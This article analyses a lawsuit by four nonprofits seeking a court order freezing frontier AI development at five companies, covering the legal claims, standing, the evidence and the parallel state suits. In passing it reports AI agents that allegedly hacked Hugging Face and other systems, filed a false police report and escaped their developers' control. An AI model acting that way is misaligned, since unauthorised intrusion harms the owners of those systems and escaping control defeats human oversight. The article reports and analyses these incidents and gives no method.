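On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop five companies from building more capable AI. Public Citizen, the children's-safety group Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund are watchdogs, while the Alliance for Secure AI is a safety organisation. They campaigned jointly, sharing a complaint and a lawyer. Their request was more drastic than anything watchdogs and safety advocates had previously sought together from a court or legislature. A freeze imposed by a judge would not need an antitrust waiver.

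The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence, SpaceX's AI division, according to Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they also sued the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to keep OpenAI's business safe. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed their complaint in San Francisco Superior Court.

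### Why each plaintiff joined

The plaintiffs gave their reasons in a joint press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*. In it, Phil Aroneanu, founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund, discussed work, schools and electricity bills. He wanted a freeze until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future".

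Brooke Istook, Heat Initiative's chief executive, first cited harm that she said had already happened, such as chatbots pushing children towards suicide. She said, "We refuse to wait until there's nothing left to protect," and feared that the protections her group had spent years fighting for would not be enough if companies built systems they could not control.

Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, objected to executives' "unhinged risk-taking at the public's expense". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI accused the companies of "now handing over AI research and development to AI itself". He was the only one of the four to mention AI building AI, which many safety advocates consider the most likely way to lose control of AI.

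These reasons imply different conditions for ending a freeze. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced AI, Steinhauser's main objection would disappear, but Aroneanu could still object that a few billionaires were making the decisions. The four groups can postpone that disagreement because they all want the same court order now.

### Public Citizen and the companies' warnings

Three months earlier, Public Citizen had criticized OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their open letter that August, which warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks. Common Dreams reported that J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called the companies' hypocrisy "equal parts staggering and disgusting" because the industry had spent years fighting regulation.

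Without calling the warning false, Branch argued that if the threat was serious enough to require urgent government action, it also required binding rules and independent oversight. Accountable Tech and its partners had reasoned similarly in 2023. A watchdog can make this argument without deciding whether the companies are right about the danger.

In court, Public Citizen can no longer leave that question open. Weissman has now cited the companies' "endless warnings" as a reason for a judge to intervene, and a judge is unlikely to halt an industry over a danger the plaintiffs themselves do not believe in. An executive can be a hypocrite and still be right about the danger, so the two positions are consistent. But defence lawyers could quote other watchdogs who in 2023 dismissed such warnings as a way of flattering the companies.

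Public Citizen's position had already shifted somewhat before August. In March it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for prohibiting superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack can't fully explain the later change, because the attack happened before Branch's statement. The executives' own calls in September to slow down may have mattered more, because they made a demand for a freeze look less extreme.

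### The legal claim, step by step

Nagle reports that the plaintiffs made a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Despite its name, the law covers more than competition between businesses and prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, because a practice that breaks another law usually counts as unfair competition too. Private plaintiffs cannot win damages under it, but they can ask for a court order to stop the practice, which is what these plaintiffs want.

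Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The companies build and release AI systems that they do not fully understand and cannot reliably control.
2. Some of these systems have already broken into other people's computers, and more capable ones could do far worse.
3. This conduct is a public nuisance. It also violates California's policies on developing frontier AI safely and protecting computers from unauthorised access.
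4. The companies are responsible for what their systems do, even if no person told the systems to do it.
5. A judge may therefore forbid the conduct as an unlawful or unfair business practice.

According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs identified five practices as unlawful. Two concern development: letting AI systems improve themselves, and building artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. No California statute forbids companies from building artificial general intelligence, so the plaintiffs' case against that practice depends heavily on nuisance law and on a judge's sense of what is unfair.

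A public nuisance is something that harms the health, property or comfort of a whole community, such as a factory polluting a town's water. The nonprofits say the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of their property, including their computers. Lawyers had already used the idea against AI companies. In a case about AI-generated sexual images of children, one described a public nuisance as "not just something that is problematic for our clients" (Michigan Public, 2026).

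Normally, a private group can sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a kind of injury that the general public has not. The Unfair Competition Law may offer a way around this rule, because the plaintiffs are using nuisance to show that a business practice is unlawful rather than suing for nuisance directly. The companies will probably argue that this evades the rule.

The claim about computer access has the clearest factual support. Besides the Hugging Face attack, the plaintiffs cite incidents in which agents allegedly reached a government health database and a state's vote-count data. California's computer-crime statute mainly covers people who knowingly access a system without permission. A company could reply that it didn't know about the intrusion or want it to happen.

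The plaintiffs answer part of this reply with a recent California law. Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* that the law bars a developer from defending itself by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could not, for example, escape liability just by saying that the agents decided on their own to attack Hugging Face. The rule suits both groups because safety advocates can maintain that an AI system may act against its developer's wishes, and watchdogs can maintain, as Gebru and her co-authors did in 2023, that the developer is still to blame.

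The rule removes one excuse, but a developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. The rule also concerns harm to the plaintiff, but the agents attacked Hugging Face, not Public Citizen.

### What the order would forbid

The plaintiffs want a judge to stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on 12 November 2026. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, they also want to bar AI systems from conducting or directing, on their own, research to make AI more capable. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the plaintiffs are not asking any company to withdraw an existing product, so people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

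A court order has to be clear enough for a company to know when it is disobeying, and "more capable" is hard to define. If Anthropic trained a model that was better at mathematics than its current best but worse at hacking, somebody would have to decide which ability counted. The judge would also have to say whether a company's best model can be one it has not released. If the judge based OpenAI's limit on the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could release that model without breaking the order.

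The ban on AI-directed research raises a similar problem, because engineers already use AI to write much of their code. A judge would have to decide when the AI stops helping with the research and starts directing it.

A separate limit for each company would preserve any lead one of them had on the day of the filing. The safety plaintiff may not care much about this, but an anti-monopoly group might, because the freeze would legally protect a company with a better model from competition by the other four for as long as the freeze lasted.

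### Do the nonprofits have standing?

Standing is the right to bring a particular case. No defendant had filed a response by 13 November, so the discussion of the companies' defences below is analysis, except where it describes what OpenAI argued in an earlier case. Most of the answers suggested here for the plaintiffs are also analysis.

To have standing in federal court, plaintiffs must show that they have suffered an injury that is "real, and not abstract". *The Article III Standing Problem for AI Scraping Anti Circumvention Claims* (Vandevelde, Samplin and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is not enough to show that the defendant broke a law. In 2025, the AI safety advocate Tam Hunt sued OpenAI to keep its products out of Hawaii until it had adopted safety measures. He also claimed public nuisance. A federal court found that he lacked standing, but it let him rewrite four of his five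 claims (Midpage, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*, 2025).

The nonprofits avoided the federal rule by suing in state court. Most of the companies have their headquarters in California, which makes it harder for them to move a purely state-law case to federal court. But since 2004, the Unfair Competition Law has itself required private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property because of the practice.

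The four groups say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that each company's models threaten, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. They have a good precedent in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the association's staff had spent time helping doctors deal with an insurer's policy. The California Supreme Court held that this could count as a loss if the organisation was pursuing an existing mission and not just preparing to sue.

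Heat Initiative could fit this precedent well if dangerous chatbots drew its staff away from other work on children's safety. The Alliance for Secure AI may find it harder to prove a diversion, because it already planned to warn people about advanced AI. The case could probably go ahead even if only one of the four qualified.

The companies could argue that a freeze on future models would not remedy the plaintiffs' own loss. Any money the groups have already spent was a response to existing models and how companies are developing them, and the order the groups want would leave existing models in use.

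### Is the danger of future harm enough?

Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge can stop a company that only "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, so the plaintiffs do not have to wait for a catastrophe. Judges have also stopped nuisances before they began, but they usually want strong evidence that the harm will follow. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* suggests by its title that some lawyers were sceptical even before the nonprofits sued.

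The plaintiffs' best evidence is that AI systems have already escaped control. They cite agents that hacked private companies and one that submitted a false police report. Hetzscholdt, a newsletter writer who analysed the 63-page complaint, finds the evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but thinks the case for the order they seek is "considerably more difficult".

One reason he gives is that the plaintiffs tend to treat incomplete understanding as an inability to control. Nobody can predict everything about an aircraft or a drug, but regulators allow both because people can test and monitor them. This is a fair criticism, but the comparison also helps the plaintiffs, because regulators approve aircraft and drugs before anyone sells them, and in November 2026 no American law required similar approval for a frontier model. The plaintiffs complain that no other industry may treat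 "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

The companies will also want the judge to consider them separately. The best-documented attacks involved models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta could argue that other companies' mistakes are weak evidence about its own systems. The plaintiffs would then need evidence about Meta's models or about dangers that all such models share.

The plaintiffs could also rely on the size of the threatened harm. If they ask for an order before trial, a California judge will weigh their chance of winning against the harm each side might suffer in the meantime. Severe harm on one side can partly make up for a doubtful claim. Extinction is the most severe harm anyone can allege, but if a judge accepted the argument however small the probability, it could justify banning almost anything. The plaintiffs therefore need a believable estimate of the risk.

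The plaintiffs also face a practical obstacle. A private plaintiff that wins an order before trial must normally post a bond to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. A delay could cost these companies billions of dollars, and no nonprofit could cover a loss of that size. California exempts its own officials from this requirement, which is one advantage of Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed four days later. As attorney general, he also did not need to show that he had lost money.

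### Do executives' statements prove danger?

The plaintiffs rely heavily on statements by the companies' leaders for a believable estimate. Courts generally don't accept statements made out of court as proof that they are true, but they make an exception when a party's own words are used against it. The companies could therefore struggle to keep many of these statements out of the case, though the statements vary a lot in how much they prove.

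OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack is probably the most useful. In August the company called the attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that, without adequate controls, agents could take "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI was describing an event in its own systems and had strong reason not to exaggerate.

Anthropic's 10 November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission is also fairly strong evidence, because a company can face penalties for misleading investors. In it, Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. But companies that sell shares tend to list every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Anthropic did not say how likely such an incident was.

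In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. He was talking about AI in general. A judge would need to know how likely the next model from one of these five companies is to cause serious harm, which his estimate does not measure.

Sam Altman's remark is the weakest evidence. The plaintiffs quote him as saying that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there will be great companies in the meantime. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt quoted the remark with "sort of" before "lead" and conceded that Altman was probably joking. Altman made the remark in June 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, so a judge might not treat it as the company's statement.

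The plaintiffs also quote people who have left the companies. David Robinson, a former safety official at OpenAI, warned in October that the risks were "much larger" than those of a nuclear meltdown, according to Common Dreams. He no longer speaks for OpenAI, so the plaintiffs would probably need him to testify. His testimony could still be stronger evidence than Altman's joke, because he could explain what he saw.

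Both sides can cite the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) paraphrased it. The plaintiffs can argue that the signatories recognised the danger, and the companies can respond that the signatories did not think the time to slow down had come.

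Using warnings this way should worry safety advocates more than watchdogs, because safety advocates have learned a good deal from executives' frank statements about risk and from the companies' published risk reports. If a court treats such statements as confessions, company lawyers will tell executives to stop making them. Laws like SB 53 reduce the problem by requiring some disclosure, but they can't make an executive say what he privately thinks the odds are.

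### Can a state court halt a national industry?

A California judge can order companies headquartered in the state to stop an activity wherever they carry it out. The US Constitution limits how far one state may burden business in others. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. An order to stop training AI models at data centres in other states would go considerably further than that ban.

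The companies are more likely to argue that a judge should not decide such a question. OpenAI said in Hunt's case that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to a copy of his essay on Today Headline. California courts also decline some unfair-competition cases that would require them to set complex economic policy. The plaintiffs say they are asking the court only to apply existing law. That claim is more plausible for an order against hacking than for one that would indefinitely freeze the abilities of five companies' models.

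California's own laws may cause the plaintiffs more trouble. SB 53 relies on disclosure and lets developers build what they like, and Newsom vetoed the tougher SB 1047. Judges may not use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid a practice that legislators have clearly permitted. The plaintiffs can answer that requiring a company to describe a danger does not permit it to create one. That seems to be the right reading of SB 53, but it would still be odd for a judge to impose a stricter rule than the one the governor rejected.

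The Trump administration might also intervene. When the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's AI company over pollution, the administration wanted the case dismissed, arguing that cutting off power to AI used by the Department of War would harm national security (Fortune, 2026). The government would have less obvious authority over a case brought under California law, but a judge would probably listen to the same national security argument.

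Federal officials had also begun deciding which models companies could release, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*. The companies could claim that a state freeze conflicts with those decisions. But Protect Democracy says officials set up the process without legislation, and an informal process is a much weaker basis for overriding state law than an act of Congress.

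Finally, the order would bind only the five companies. Chinese developers and American companies that the plaintiffs did not sue could continue development. In their statements at the time of filing, the plaintiffs did not explain how they would deal with this. They could argue that a court should not excuse a dangerous practice on the grounds that others might continue it, which is how courts would treat a polluter. That argument may reassure lawyers more than safety advocates who mainly fear a race with China.

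### The states' suits against OpenAI

State officials had already asked courts for something similar. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June, and eight other states followed in October. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes all three efforts.

| Who sued | Defendants | Main complaint | Limit sought on development |
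|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 2026 | OpenAI and Sam Altman | OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe and harmed children | No new models without outside oversight (requested in September) |
| Eight states, October 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits, November 2026 | Five AI developers | The companies build systems they cannot control | No models more capable than each company's current best |

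Florida Attorney General Uthmeier relied on a consumer-protection law and on public nuisance, as the nonprofits did later. He also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The states have the easier cases in most respects, because their officials have legal authority to protect the public and their cases started with people whom an existing product had allegedly hurt.

The states also asked for conditions that OpenAI could in principle meet. A judge worried about AI but reluctant to freeze its development might prefer Florida's request for outside oversight. Both groups favour independent scrutiny, so the nonprofits could present such an order as a partial victory.

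OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said after Florida's September request that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume without additional safeguards. He also said that OpenAI wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That objection did not apply to the nonprofits' lawsuit, which they filed against five companies while Florida's request was still pending.

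### Responses to the lawsuit

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No court had ruled on the nonprofits' request by 13 November, and no later ruling appears to have been reported.

Other campaigners said little about the suit in public. None of the main anti-monopoly groups joined it, nor did the Future of Life Institute or Encode, though they could support it without being plaintiffs. The watchdog EPIC had welcomed Florida's suit, saying it had "long emphasized" that no law has an exemption for AI, an argument that would also apply to this case.

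Some of the companies' other critics wanted different things. Three days before the filing, police arrested five people outside Anthropic's Manhattan offices, where climate and community groups were protesting against its planned stock-market listing because they feared a financial crash. Four of the five defendants were already facing the subscribers' lawsuit of September, which Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes. The subscribers objected to a private agreement to slow down, while the nonprofits want a public order, so the two cases do not contradict each other. But the companies' lawyers will doubtless mention one when they defend against the other.

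The companies will probably start by asking the judge to dismiss the case before anyone examines the evidence. If the judge refuses, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents and question executives under oath about the risks they have described in public. Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but the trial produced Zico Kolter's testimony about how often his committee had delayed a model. Even without winning a freeze, the nonprofits might learn similar things about all five companies.
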